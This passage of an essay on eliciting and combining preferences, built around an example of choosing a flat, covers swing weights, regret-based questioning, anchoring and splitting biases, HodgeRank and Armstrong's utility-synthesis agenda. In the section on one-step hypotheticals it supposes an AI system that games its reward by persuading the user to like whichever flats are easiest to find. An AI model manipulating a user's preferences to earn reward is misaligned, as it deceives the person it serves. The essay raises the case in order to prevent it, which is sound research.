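Mira's answer of 40 means that cutting a journey from 60 minutes to 40 is worth as much to her as cutting it from 40 to 10. The examples below use straight lines anyway, to keep the arithmetic short.

The standard gamble, which earlier gave flat 2 a utility of 0.6, also works within one dimension. With rent and quiet fixed, the adviser offers Mira either a certain 35-minute commute or a gamble that gives either 10 or 60 minutes. The utility of 35 minutes is the probability of getting 10 minutes at which she is indifferent between the two options. Her answer includes her dislike of risk, so it may differ from the value that midpoint questions give. Including that dislike is useful when the decision itself is risky, for instance if her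 employer may move the office.

But people don't weight outcomes by their exact probabilities. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992 that people give a 50 per cent chance of a gain a weight of about 0.42. If Mira is typical and is indifferent at a probability of 0.5, her utility for the 35-minute commute is closer to 0.42 than to 0.5.

### Swing weights and exchange rates

Swing weighting starts from a hypothetical flat at the worst end of every range. It costs 1,300 euros, is 60 minutes from work and scores 0 for quiet. The adviser asks Mira which one dimension she would most like to move from its worst level to its best. She picks rent, so this swing gets 100 points. She rates the other swings relative to it, giving 60 points to commute and 40 to quiet. Dividing the points by their total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for rent, 0.3 for commute and 0.2 for quiet.

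| | Weight | Value for flat 1 | Value for flat 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent (900 or 1,200 euros) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Commute (50 or 20 minutes) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Quiet (8 or 4) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.62 | 0.42 |

Flat 1 wins. The weights also contain Mira's exchange rates. A euro of rent is worth 0.5/500 = 0.001 on the overall scale and a minute of commuting is worth 0.3/50 = 0.006, so she would pay 6 euros a month to shorten her commute by a minute. By the same calculation, a point of quiet is worth 20 euros. A minute less each way on 20 working days saves her 40 minutes a month, which puts her time at 9 euros an hour, well below the 15 that flat 2 would cost her. (The earlier example of the flat with a study assumed that she would pay 15.)

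The adviser could also ask for the exchange rate directly with a matching question, in which Mira fills in the number that makes two options equally good. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about electric cars. If a car with a range of 200 km costs 30,000 euros, what price would make a car with a range of 400 km equally attractive? Two imaginary buyers answer 34,000 and 43,000 euros, so an extra kilometre is worth 20 euros to one and 65 to the other. Both methods assume that the person is willing to accept less on one dimension in exchange for more on another.

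### A weight means nothing without its range

Suppose the most expensive and the cheapest flats disappear from the market, and rents now run from 900 to 1,200 euros. If the adviser keeps the weights at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a euro becomes worth 0.5/300, and the value of a minute of commuting falls from 6 euros to 3.60, even though Mira's preferences haven't changed.

The error can change the recommendation. Suppose she is choosing between two equally quiet flats, one at 1,000 euros with a 40-minute commute and one at 1,100 euros with a 20-minute commute. At 6 euros a minute, the 20 minutes saved are worth 120 euros, so she should take the more expensive flat. At 3.60 euros a minute, they are worth 72 euros, so she should take the cheaper one. The correct weights for the new range are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, because the swing in rent is now three fifths as large. With these weights, a minute is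 again worth 6 euros.

Swing weighting should correct for this, because the question mentions both ends of the range, but people adjust too little. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports experiments that varied the range and compared two ways of obtaining weights. The weights moved less than the theory requires with both methods, though the bias was smaller when researchers inferred the weights by regression than when people stated ratios of importance. If Mira moved her weights only halfway to the correct ones, the implied value of a minute would be about 4.60 euros.

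In the same experiments, weights were no better when people relied on their own intuition about the range. Yet Parnell and Trainor (2009) write that many analysts who don't know the mathematics ask only how important each dimension is. If an adviser tells Mira "you value a minute at 6 euros", she can dispute it, but she can't check "commuting has a weight of 0.3" unless she remembers the ranges.

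### Choosing the next question

Asking Mira for every midpoint and every swing would tire her, and most of her answers would not change which flat she should take. A system can instead start with rough limits on her exchange rates and choose each question by how much her answer could affect the decision.

Suppose the adviser knows only that a minute is worth between 2 and 14 euros to her, and a point of quiet between 10 and 30. Call these values m and q. In euros a month, flat 1 is better than flat 2 by

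300 − 30m + 4q

If m is 14 and q is 10, flat 2 is better by 80 euros. If m is 2 and q is 30, flat 1 is better by 360. The regret of a choice is how much worse it is than the best choice, so the largest possible regret is 80 euros for flat 1 and 360 for flat 2. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is flat 1.

Craig Boutilier and colleagues based an elicitation method on this rule in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation Using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (2006). The method looks for questions that will quickly reduce the largest possible regret. A good question for Mira is whether she would pay 380 euros more a month for a commute 30 minutes shorter.

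- If she says no, m is at most 12.67. Flat 1 remains the recommendation, and it can be at most 40 euros worse than flat 2.
- If she says yes, m is at least 12.67. The recommendation changes to flat 2, which can be at most 40 euros worse than flat 1.

Either answer halves the largest possible regret. A question about quiet would leave it at 80 if the answer showed that she cares little about quiet.

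The alternative is to calculate the expected value of information, as Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr proposed in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000). This requires probabilities. If all values of m and q within the limits are equally likely, flat 1 is better by 140 euros on average. Among questions about how much she would pay for the 30 minutes, the one about 380 euros is again the best. The probability that Mira says yes is one in nine, and switching to flat 2 would then gain her 20 euros a month on average, so the question is worth 20/9, or about 2.20 euros a month. A question about quiet alone is worth nothing, because flat 1 would still be better on average whatever she answered.

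The two rules choose the same question here but give it different importance. Minimax regret needs no probabilities, which helps when the adviser knows nothing about Mira, but it uses questions on unlikely preferences. For example, only someone who values a minute at more than 11.33 euros could prefer flat 2.

Both calculations consider only the next question. A question that is useless alone may be valuable as the first of two, and Boutilier showed in 2002 how to plan whole sequences, though this takes much more computation. Darius Braziunas and Boutilier extended the regret method to generalised additive models, and in 2010 they tested it on 40 people in a system that helps students find rented accommodation. They studied whether the method finds good flats and whether users understand and accept recommendations based on worst cases, which simulations can't measure.

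#### How many questions

With straight-line scales, Mira's utility function has only two unknown numbers, m and q, and two exact matching answers would determine it. If each of the three scales could bend at three known points, it would have twelve slopes. One of them only sets the unit, which leaves eleven numbers to find. Auriau and colleagues prove that a finite number of matching questions is enough even when two people answer every question and the analyst doesn't know whose answer is whose. Their proof assumes that neither person makes an error.

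A comparison gives less information than a matching answer because it is only a yes or a no. Kevin Jamieson and Robert Nowak showed in 2011 that a system that chooses its comparisons well can rank n options described by d dimensions with a number of comparisons that grows roughly as d log n. Ranking n unrelated options takes about n log n. Using dimensions therefore saves many comparisons when there are many flats and few dimensions, provided the dimensions are the right ones.

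Options with many parts are hard to judge as a whole. *Decomposition Strategies for Constructive Preference Elicitation* (Dragone, Teso and colleagues, 2018) considers systems that assemble an option for the user, who then improves it a little. If Mira were planning the layout of a whole flat, the method would show her one part at a time and learn from her changes to it. This reduces her effort and the computing time, and the paper reports promising results on one artificial and two realistic problems.

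#### Questions from language models

A language model can generate questions about things that no one has turned into a numerical scale, but it is not necessarily good at choosing which question to ask. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines a language model with a statistical procedure. The language model proposes the dimensions. The statistical procedure tracks which weights are still plausible and selects the comparison expected to narrow them down most, which the language model puts into ordinary words. In studies with real users, the combination did better than either the language model or the statistical procedure alone.

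*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar advantage with simulated users. Recommendations scored 1 if the item the user wanted was ranked first, 1/2 if it was second, and so on, and 0 if it was outside the top ten. After ten turns, the best score was 0.27 for the combined method and 0.17 for a language model working alone. Even the combined method did not reliably find what the user wanted in that time. The simulated users also had fixed preferences, which real users may not have.

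### How reliable the answers are

#### The starting point

Midpoint questions begin with a suggestion from the adviser, and Sun and colleagues tested whether that suggestion matters. They recruited 440 people in six European countries to consider flats that differed in rent, from 700 to 1,500 euros, and in distance to work. Of the 404 who finished, they excluded 84 who gave levels outside the range or the same level for all three midpoints. About a fifth of those who finished had therefore not managed to follow the procedure.

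The researchers suggested low rents (860 and then 1,020 euros) to one group and high rents (1,340 and then 1,180) to another before asking for the midpoint. The low group put it 42 per cent of the way up the range and the high group 49 per cent, which on the full range is 1,036 and 1,092 euros. For distance, the figures were 40 and 45 per cent. The consistency check doesn't catch this bias, because a person who starts too low tends to put all three midpoints too low, so the midpoints still fit together.

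Three other groups received either no suggestion or both a low and a high one. For rent, their midpoints fell between those of the first two groups, at 43 to 46 per cent. For distance, the groups with two suggestions had midpoints of 39 and 40 per cent, no higher than the group given only the low suggestion, and the overall test across the five groups narrowly missed significance. So the evidence for these remedies is better for rent than for distance. The easiest remedy is to make no suggestion and let Mira name the level herself.

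#### The reference dimension

Weights have a similar problem. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) reports on 336 people from the same online survey who answered matching questions about flats with three dimensions: rent, distance to work and distance to the shops. The paper calculates each person's weights twice, once from questions that compared the other dimensions with the most important one and once from questions that compared them with the least important.

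| Average weight | Against the most important | Against the least important | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important dimension | 0.592 | 0.553 | 0.581 |
| Middle dimension | 0.272 | 0.331 | 0.299 |
| Least important dimension | 0.135 | 0.116 | 0.116 |

The researchers attribute this to people starting from the worst level of the dimension they are adjusting and stopping too soon. Mira's weights imply that cutting the rent from 1,300 to 1,000 euros is as good as cutting the commute from 60 minutes to 10. If she is asked to lower the rent until it matches that commute cut and stops at 1,050, commuting appears to be worth less than it is. If she is asked to shorten the commute until it matches the full swing in quiet, stopping too soon makes commuting appear to be worth more than it is, because a smaller cut seems to match the whole swing.

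Some discrepancies were larger than the averages. For one participant, the two methods' weights for the middle dimension differed by 0.655. The researchers recommend combining both sets of questions. The combined weights lie between the other two or match one of them, but this is largely a result of the formula used to combine them. The experiment shows that the two methods disagree, but it doesn't show that the combined weights are closer to what people want, because nobody knows the participants' true weights.

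Swing weighting has been less accurate in tasks with a right answer. Sun and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Rezaei in which people gave too much weight to the less important dimensions and too little to the more important ones.

#### Choosing, pricing and matching

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported a more serious inconsistency in 1971. They offered people pairs of gambles with nearly the same expected value. In one pair, the safer gamble gave a 99 per cent chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1 per cent chance of losing 1 dollar. The riskier one gave a 33 per cent chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67 per cent chance of losing 2 dollars. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked to price each separately. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the riskier gamble higher every time they had chosen the safer one.

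No utility function can represent both answers, because one requires the safe gamble to have the higher utility and the other requires it to have the lower. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the result in 1979, suspecting that poor incentives or confused participants had caused it. They paid people according to their answers and found the same reversals.

The usual explanation is that people start from the sums they could win when they have to name a sum of money, but pay more attention to the odds when they choose. Sun and colleagues cite later work in which reversals were less common when the outcomes were not monetary. Rent is in euros, so if the adviser asks Mira what rent would make a flat acceptable, she may give rent more weight than she would when choosing between two flats.

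People's answers to matching questions also differ from their choices. Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, asked people about two road-safety programmes. One would leave 500 casualties a year and cost 55 million dollars, and the other would leave 570 and cost 12 million. When people chose between them, 67 per cent took the one with fewer casualties. Other participants saw the same figures with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4 per cent of them gave an amount that implied a preference for the programme with fewer casualties. People apparently rely more on the most important dimension when they choose than when they match, so an exchange rate from matching questions may not predict choices.

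#### Splitting a dimension

If the adviser splits quiet into two dimensions, noise from the street and noise from the neighbours, their weights should add up to the old weight of 0.2. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, found that the weights of split dimensions add up to more than the original weight. People gave extra weight to whichever part of the problem the researchers had described in more detail.

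*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* suggests that this happens because people start from equal weights and adjust too little. Suppose Mira moves only halfway from equal weights to her real ones. With three dimensions, quiet gets 0.27, halfway between 0.33 and 0.2. When quiet is split into two kinds of noise, making four dimensions, each kind gets 0.175, halfway between 0.25 and 0.1, so quiet gets 0.35 in total. If the explanation is right, an analyst can estimate how far people adjust and correct the weights.

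However, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports an experiment in which splitting a dimension sometimes lowered its weight, and suggests that people's answers mostly reflect how they rank the dimensions by importance. Suppose Mira gives 3 points to rent, 2 to commute and 1 to quiet, so commute has a weight of 0.33 and quiet 0.17. If the adviser splits quiet into two dimensions and Mira ranks both last, scoring the four dimensions 4, 3, 2 and 1, the two halves of quiet get 3 of the 10 points and its weight rises to 0.3. If the adviser splits commute instead and she ranks both halves last, its weight falls from 0.33 to 0.3.

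*Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) points out that averaging over many people pulls weights towards equality, so a bias in the averages may not appear in any individual's weights. An adviser with one client can ask her for weights twice, once with quiet as a single dimension and once with it split, and show her any difference.

Gambles show a similar effect. In *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, Guhling and Römeis (2026) report a preregistered experiment with real payments. They displayed one chance event as two separate ones without changing the overall odds. The first split raised by about 19.5 percentage points the share of people who chose the option with the better outcome in that event, and further splits added less. The layout of a standard gamble may therefore affect the utility measured with it.

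#### Stated and fitted weights

An adviser can also ask Mira to rate many flats and estimate her weights by regression, without asking her about the weights directly. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed studies that compared weights estimated this way with the weights people stated. People overstated the influence of minor considerations and understated that of major ones. They thought they used many pieces of information fairly evenly, but three pieces usually accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variation in their judgements that the regression could predict.

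Stated and fitted weights can differ even when people know their own weights. A fitted weight depends on how much each dimension varies among the flats Mira rated, but she may have had a different range in mind when she stated hers. Fitted weights are also unreliable when dimensions vary together, as with the simulated driver who seemed to care about fuel consumption because it fell with travel time. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty later found that many people could pick out their own fitted weights from a list that included other people's, so these people knew more about their weights than they could put into numbers.

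#### When equal weights are good enough

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes asked how much accuracy depends on having the right weights. He compared human judges with two kinds of weighted sum. One took its weights from regression, and the other put every measure on the same scale and weighted them all equally. The figures are correlations between the predictions and the actual outcomes.

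| Outcome to predict | Average human judge | Regression weights, new cases | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Grades of graduate students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

Equal weights beat the judges in all three cases. They also beat the regression in two, because weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance. The analyst still has to choose the right measures and correctly identify whether each one counts for or against.

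Equal weights also put flat 1 ahead, by 0.60 to 0.47. But Dawes's result applies less well to flats than to students. He was predicting an outcome that anyone could later check, whereas Mira's weights are part of what she wants. Measures of ability also tend to rise and fall together, so most ways of weighting them produce a similar order, whereas flats close to work usually cost more. If each pair of Mira's three dimensions had a correlation of 0.5, a score with equal weights would have a correlation of 0.98 with her own score. That would fall to 0.94 if the dimensions were unrelated, and to 0.87 if low rents and short commutes had a correlation of −0.6 and quiet were unrelated to both. The weights therefore matter most when she has to give up one thing to get another, which is when she needs an adviser.

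### Questions that create preferences

Slovic and many other psychologists think people often have no exchange rate between rent and quiet until someone asks, and then construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. If they are right, Mira may not have definite weights for bad questions to distort, although the word "bias", as used so far, suggests that she does.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on this research and conclude that eliciting a preference affects how it forms. People like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the probabilities are the same. After choosing between two options, people also often value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. An adviser who asks Mira to choose between nearly equal flats twenty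 times may therefore help produce the pattern that the regression then finds.

Kanwal and Tran think designers should govern how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, rather than treat those preferences as fixed targets. They want people's values to remain coherent, to be protected from manipulation, and to be ones they endorse on reflection. The last condition requires working out which changes Mira would endorse, and she may not have decided that either.

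In the 2026 study of weights, the order of the average weights was the same whichever dimension served as the reference, and 85 per cent of participants put rent first, so the experiments do not show that preferences are arbitrary. The ratio of the middle weight to the top one was about 0.46 with one method and 0.60 with the other, a difference of about 30 per cent. For Mira, that would be the difference between 6 and 7.80 euros a minute. If a point of quiet is worth 20 euros, flat 1 is better until a minute is worth 12.67 euros, so the adviser doesn't need an exact figure for this decision. A range of exchange rates summarises her answers more accurately than a single rate, and the minimax regret method can work with a range.

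### One-step hypotheticals

In his agenda, Armstrong says that questions can create a partial preference where there was none, and that the longer the questioner and the person interact, the more extreme the results can be. The danger grows if the questioner has a stake in the answers. For example, a system rewarded for satisfying the utility function it is still learning from Mira could earn reward by persuading her to love the flats that are easiest to find. Armstrong argues that designers can remove this incentive.

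Armstrong also limits the questions, by defining a person's basic preferences at a given time as those that one-step hypotheticals would bring out. These are short questions that put her in no unusual state of mind and change her as little as possible, such as "Would you rather save 20 minutes each way or 120 euros a month?" An hour's conversation about what kind of life she wants would not qualify, even if it ended with a question about commuting. If a short question sets off a long chain of reasoning, he counts the result as composite, meaning it involves several partial preferences.

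Some preferences depend on a condition, such as wanting a different sort of neighbourhood from the last one, or wanting to be persuaded by a good argument. Armstrong accepts these only if a small amount of information, too little to manipulate the person, can meet the condition. He would give less weight to answers about extreme situations, because people's concepts may not fit those situations.

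The rule would stop a system from gradually talking Mira into something. It would do much less to prevent the effects in the experiments above, nearly all of which came from short, ordinary questions. "Which gamble would you rather play?" and "What is the lowest price you would sell it for?" are both one-step hypotheticals, and people's answers to them conflict. Armstrong plans to collect the conflicting preferences with their weights and resolve them in the synthesis, but the result depends on how many questions of each kind the system includes. For example, a hundred pricing questions and ten choices would favour the risky gamble.

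No one could ask Mira all the questions either. The full construction involves millions of hypothetical answers, and a system would have to predict most of them. An advantage of prediction is that a question can't influence her if nobody asks it. But the model would have learned from answers to questions that somebody did ask, and the asking may have influenced those answers.

An adviser can choose the form of question by looking at the decision Mira faces. If she will see four flats on Saturday and take one, the adviser should ask her to choose from sets of four, since pairwise comparisons may produce a cycle and the format of a forced ranking rules cycles out. If she will have to name a rent in a negotiation, a pricing question is closer to what she will do. This works for a single decision. For a utility function meant to cover every decision, there is no single situation to base the questions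 on, so whoever builds it must still decide which answers count.

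## Combining elementary preferences into one utility function

After deciding which of Mira's answers count, an adviser still has to combine those separate comparisons into one utility function. Armstrong has proposed two ways to do this. He abandoned the first after finding a small example where it goes wrong.

### Adding up normalised preferences

The first method turns each partial preference into a utility function over all outcomes, with a neutral score for every outcome the preference doesn't cover. It scales these functions to a common size, multiplies each by the weight of its preference, and adds them up.

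Armstrong's example has five outcomes, which can stand for five flats. Mira prefers A to B, B to C, A to C, B to D and B to E, each with a weight of 1. A preference between two flats gives the preferred one ½ and the other −½.

| Preference | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | ½ | −½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B over C | 0 | ½ | −½ | 0 | 0 |
| A over C | ½ | 0 | −½ | 0 | 0 |
| B over D | 0 | ½ | 0 | −½ | 0 |
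| B over E | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | −1 | −½ | −½ |

A and B come out equal, although Mira prefers A the only time she compares them. This happens because B appears in more comparisons. If she also preferred B to a sixth flat, B would rise to 1½ and rank above A.

The gap between A and C is wrong as well. The preferences for A over B and B over C put A one unit above C. Adding the preference for A over C, which those two already imply, doubles the gap.

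The adviser could ask Mira to compare A with D and E, and her answers would return A to the top of the ranking. But Armstrong points out that she may only be able to answer by reasoning that A beats B and B beats D. She would then be repeating preferences she has already stated, and a ranking shouldn't depend on how often someone asks her to repeat them.

### Fitting the gaps instead

Armstrong's replacement treats each preference as a request for a certain distance between two outcomes. If Mira prefers H to G with weight w, and nothing else bears on either flat, U(H) − U(G) should equal w. When the requests conflict, the method picks the utility function that minimises what Armstrong calls the energy:

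Σ w·(w − (U(H) − U(G)))²

In the example every w is 1, and only differences matter, so we can set U(B) = 0. D appears in one term, (1 + D)², which is zero when D = −1. The same goes for E. That leaves

(1 − A)² + (1 + C)² + (1 − A + C)²

Setting the derivatives with respect to A and C to zero gives 2A − C = 2 and A − 2C = 2, so A = 2/3 and C = −2/3. A is now above B, as it should be. The gap between A and C is 4/3, which lies between the gap of 1 from comparing them directly and the gap of 2 from adding the comparisons of A with B and B with C.

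In the formula, the weight w sets both the distance between the outcomes and how heavily an error counts. Armstrong says that these could be separate in other agents but generally seem to go together in humans. Exceptions are easy to find. For example, Mira would rather pay 1,200 euros than 1,201 for the same flat, and she is as sure of this as of anything, but the preference is tiny. The formula would therefore give it a small w, and stronger preferences could easily override it.

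They can do so even when her preferences contain no cycle. Suppose she prefers A to B with a weight of 0.1, B to C with a weight of 1, and A to C with a weight of 0.1. Her order is A, B, C, but minimising the energy puts B above A by about 0.38. This is defensible if the weights are good measurements, because B seems far better than C, and A only slightly better than C. If the weights are rough guesses, the method has reversed a clear preference because of two vague ones.

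Most partial preferences cover more than two outcomes. Armstrong's *Toy model piece #4* represents such a preference as a map that changes a single feature of an outcome, for instance by lowering a flat's quiet score by one point. Applying the map repeatedly gives a chain of flats with quiet scores from 10 down to 0. Armstrong scales every chain to the same total length and averages the squared errors within it, so that long chains don't outweigh short ones. But the weight of a chain then depends on its range, as swing weights do. If Mira considers only quiet scores from 4 to 8, a point is worth a quarter of the chain instead of a tenth.

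### The leftover as a measure of inconsistency

Statisticians call this calculation least squares ranking on a graph. The options are points, and each comparison is a numbered line between two of them. Each point gets a score, chosen so that the differences between scores match the numbers on the lines as closely as possible. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) developed a version now called HodgeRank in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*. They had in mind datasets like Netflix ratings, where each viewer has rated only a few films, but they note that the "voters" could also be different criteria for judging the same options.

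Armstrong's weight represents both the strength of a preference and how much it counts. HodgeRank gives each line a separate number for each of these. The second number can be, for example, the number of times people compared the pair.

Least squares also shows what was wrong with the first method, Armstrong's sum. When every pair has been compared once, an option's least squares score is proportional to its wins minus its losses, which is also what adding normalised preferences gives. The Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method, uses the same logic, and Jiang and colleagues describe HodgeRank as a generalisation of the Borda count to incomplete data. When comparisons are missing, Armstrong's sum in effect counts each one as a tie. Mira never compared A with D, so the sum treats her as indifferent between them.

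The scores rarely reproduce all the comparisons exactly. Jiang and colleagues use the part the scores don't reproduce as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. Here is that part in the example.

| Comparison | Gap requested | Gap in the result | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A over C | 1 | 4/3 | −1/3 |
| B over D | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B over E | 1 | 1 | 0 |

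The requested gaps from A to B, B to C and C back to A are 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1. For any utility function, they would add up to 0 because the path ends where it started. Least squares splits the error equally, putting 1/3 on each side of the triangle. The lines to D and E aren't part of any loop, so they fit perfectly.

*Least Squares Ranking on Graphs* (2010) notes that the leftover is zero exactly when the data are consistent, but that the calculation produces a ranking either way. An adviser who looks only at the ranking would not notice if the data didn't support one.

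Jiang and colleagues split the leftover further into a local part, which comes from inconsistent triangles, and a global part, which comes from longer loops that contain no inconsistent triangle. Suppose Mira prefers flat 1 to flat 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 1, and has not compared 1 with 3 or 2 with 4. Her comparisons form a loop but no triangles. The best scores are all equal, so every preference is left over in full. If the inconsistency is mostly local, the broad ranking may still be sound. Food critics' combined preferences might form one loop among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, even though nearly all the critics prefer the second group to the first.

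When the strengths are only conventional, a small leftover from yes-or-no answers may reflect only the coding. Mira's order of A, B and C has no cycle, but the sizes of her preferences are inconsistent because 1 + 1 is not 1. The same leftover of a third would appear for anyone who ranked three flats without a cycle and had every preference coded as 1. Mira's leftover is about 7 per cent of the total, comparing sums of squares. If she had preferred C to A, making a true cycle, it would be 60 per cent.

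### Flats that nobody compared

The result puts C (−2/3) above D (−1), although Mira has never compared them. Both lost to B by the same margin, and the only difference is that C also lost to A.

The extra defeat by A raises C's score because its strength is only 1. Without it, C and D would both be at −1. If Mira prefers A to C with strength s and the other strengths stay at 1, least squares gives C a utility of −(1 + s)/3. C is above D when s is less than 2, level with it at 2 and below it when s is greater. If the adviser measured s and found it to be 1, ranking C above D is reasonable, because the gap from A to C is smaller than the two steps through B suggested, and part of the correction falls on C. If 1 is just the number the software stores for "prefers", the ranking has no basis. Someone who knows only the order of Mira's preferences should leave C and D unranked and ask her.

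The gap is worse when no chain of comparisons links two flats. Suppose we know only that Mira prefers A to C and B to D. Raising or lowering B and D together doesn't change the difference in utility within either pair, so the data don't determine whether A is better than D. Armstrong's convention is to give every linked group the same average utility. A and B then get ½, C and D get −½, and E, which belongs to no comparison, gets 0. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which includes HodgeRank among its methods for ranking language models, uses the solution with the smallest sum of squared scores. That gives each linked group an average of zero, so the two conventions agree.

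Even with agreement, the convention can be wrong. A reader of an earlier version of Armstrong's model raised an objection using two preferences, one about how much social contact people have when everybody's basic needs are met, and one about the safety net in a country where the person lives in extreme poverty. Giving both sets of worlds the same average utility would rank the better of the poor worlds above the worse of the comfortable ones. If Mira has compared two bright top-floor flats only with each other, and two damp basements only with each other, the convention also ranks the better basement above the worse top-floor flat. Asking her to compare a top-floor flat with a basement would fix this. A system could find such gaps automatically from the graph, before computing any utilities, and it should not be allowed to act on a comparison that only the convention supplies.

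### Whether a weighted sum produces compromises

So far the preferences have differed only in distances. They can also conflict, as the preferences for quiet and a short commute do in Mira's city. Armstrong's agenda weights the preferences and adds them, and he expects any compromise to emerge naturally from the sum. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

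Whether this works depends on which options exist. Suppose three flats have the following scores for quiet and commute.

| | Quiet | Commute | Equal weights | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Above the station | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Suburb | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If quiet has weight w and commute has 1 − w, the village scores w, the flat above the station scores 1 − w and the suburb scores 0.45. One of the first two is always at least 0.5, so no weights select the suburb. A rule that judges each flat by its lower score does select the suburb. If the suburb scored 0.6 on both, any weight on quiet between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it too. The altruist's case is like this second one, since gaming gives him much of the aggression he wants with little harm to anyone he helps.

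Another of Armstrong's examples shows both outcomes. In a world of a hundred people, one preference is for more people to smile, and another is against the creepiness of at least 95 people smiling. He normalises each utility function so that the best world is one unit above the average world. With equal weights, the sum peaks at 94 smiles, which is a natural compromise. If we reverse both preferences, so that smiling is bad except when nearly everybody does it, the best number of smiles is always 0 or 100, depending on the weights.

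The normalisation matters a great deal. In the original case, the dislike of universal smiling determines the best world once its weight exceeds about 0.004 times the other preference's. In the reversed case, the preference for universal smiling needs more than 1.93 times the other's weight, a threshold over 450 times as high. Armstrong likes this scaling because it gives a preference that rules out only a few worlds enough force to do so. That may be a reason for the designer to use it, but there is no sign that the person's own sense of how strongly she feels would follow the same scaling.

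#### The smooth minimum

Armstrong himself doubted that a sum suits every kind of preference. He is content to add his wishes to reduce existential risk and to reduce poverty, even if he ends up working on only one of them. He also wants to be generous and to read interesting books, and there he would complain if the sum told him never to read again. He calls preferences about what kind of person to be identity preferences, and for these he proposed a smooth minimum. If G is the utility from generosity and R the utility from reading, it is

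(λ₁e^(−G)·G + λ₂e^(−R)·R) / (e^(−G) + e^(−R))

With both λs equal to 1, this is an average of G and R in which the lower one counts for more. For the flats, it gives 0.27 to the village and 0.45 to the suburb, so the suburb wins. This smooth minimum penalizes a low score less than the strict minimum does. If the suburb's scores both fell to 0.25, the strict minimum would still choose the suburb, but the smooth minimum would choose the village.

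Armstrong's formula can give a lower result when one utility rises and the other stays the same, a flaw he doesn't discuss. If R stays at 0 while G rises from 1 to 3, the result falls from 0.27 to 0.14, so becoming more generous without reading any less counts as a loss. Raising the larger utility has this effect whenever it already exceeds the other by more than about 1.28. He offered the formula only as a sketch, and it could be replaced with −ln(e^(−G) + e^(−R)), which also favours balance but never falls when G or R rises.

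An additive model can also favour balance if its scales are curved. If we take the square root of each score, the first bit of quiet is worth more than the last. The suburb then gets 0.67 + 0.67 = 1.34, and the other two flats get 1. The straight scales therefore rule out the suburb in the table, and midpoint questions would have shown whether Mira's scales are straight. Armstrong similarly says that one can see the smooth minimum as strongly diminishing returns.

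#### Letting exchange rates decide

He later concluded that nobody should choose between these formulas in advance. The aim is to record how the person trades one thing for another at different levels of each, then find a formula that fits. A weighted sum with linear scales implies the same exchange rate at every level, whereas a strict minimum implies that someone short of quiet would give up any surplus in commute quality for a little more quiet. Asking Mira for her exchange rate at several levels would show which formula is closer to her preferences.

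This turns a question for designers into one that somebody can investigate, and it is an old investigation. Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, describes how the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone tried it in 1930. He showed one woman a bundle such as 8 hats and 8 pairs of shoes, then asked whether she preferred it to each of more than 200 other combinations. The line between the better and worse combinations was her indifference curve, along which her exchange rate can be read off. The curves fitted the formula

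u = k₁ log(hats) + k₂ log(shoes)

This is an additive model with diminishing returns. If the two constants are equal, a person with 8 hats and 8 pairs of shoes would give up slightly less than one hat for another pair of shoes, while a person with 16 hats and 4 pairs would give up slightly more than three. Thurstone estimated the constants from choices between hats and shoes and between hats and overcoats, then used them to predict her choices between shoes and overcoats. The predictions matched her choices quite well.

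That is encouraging for a sum with curved scales, but the evidence comes from one person choosing imaginary clothes, and Thurstone set aside some anomalous answers to get a smooth curve. The economists Rousseas and Hart thought his long questioning "more likely to generate a nervous breakdown than a body of valid evidence". They instead asked each student in a class a few questions about eggs and bacon, assuming that the students had the same tastes, but their own data contradicted this. An adviser with a single client like Mira has the same difficulty as Thurstone, because finding exchange rates at many levels takes many questions. Armstrong's plan also needs exchange rates for situations far from any she has lived in.

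### Majority rule inside one head

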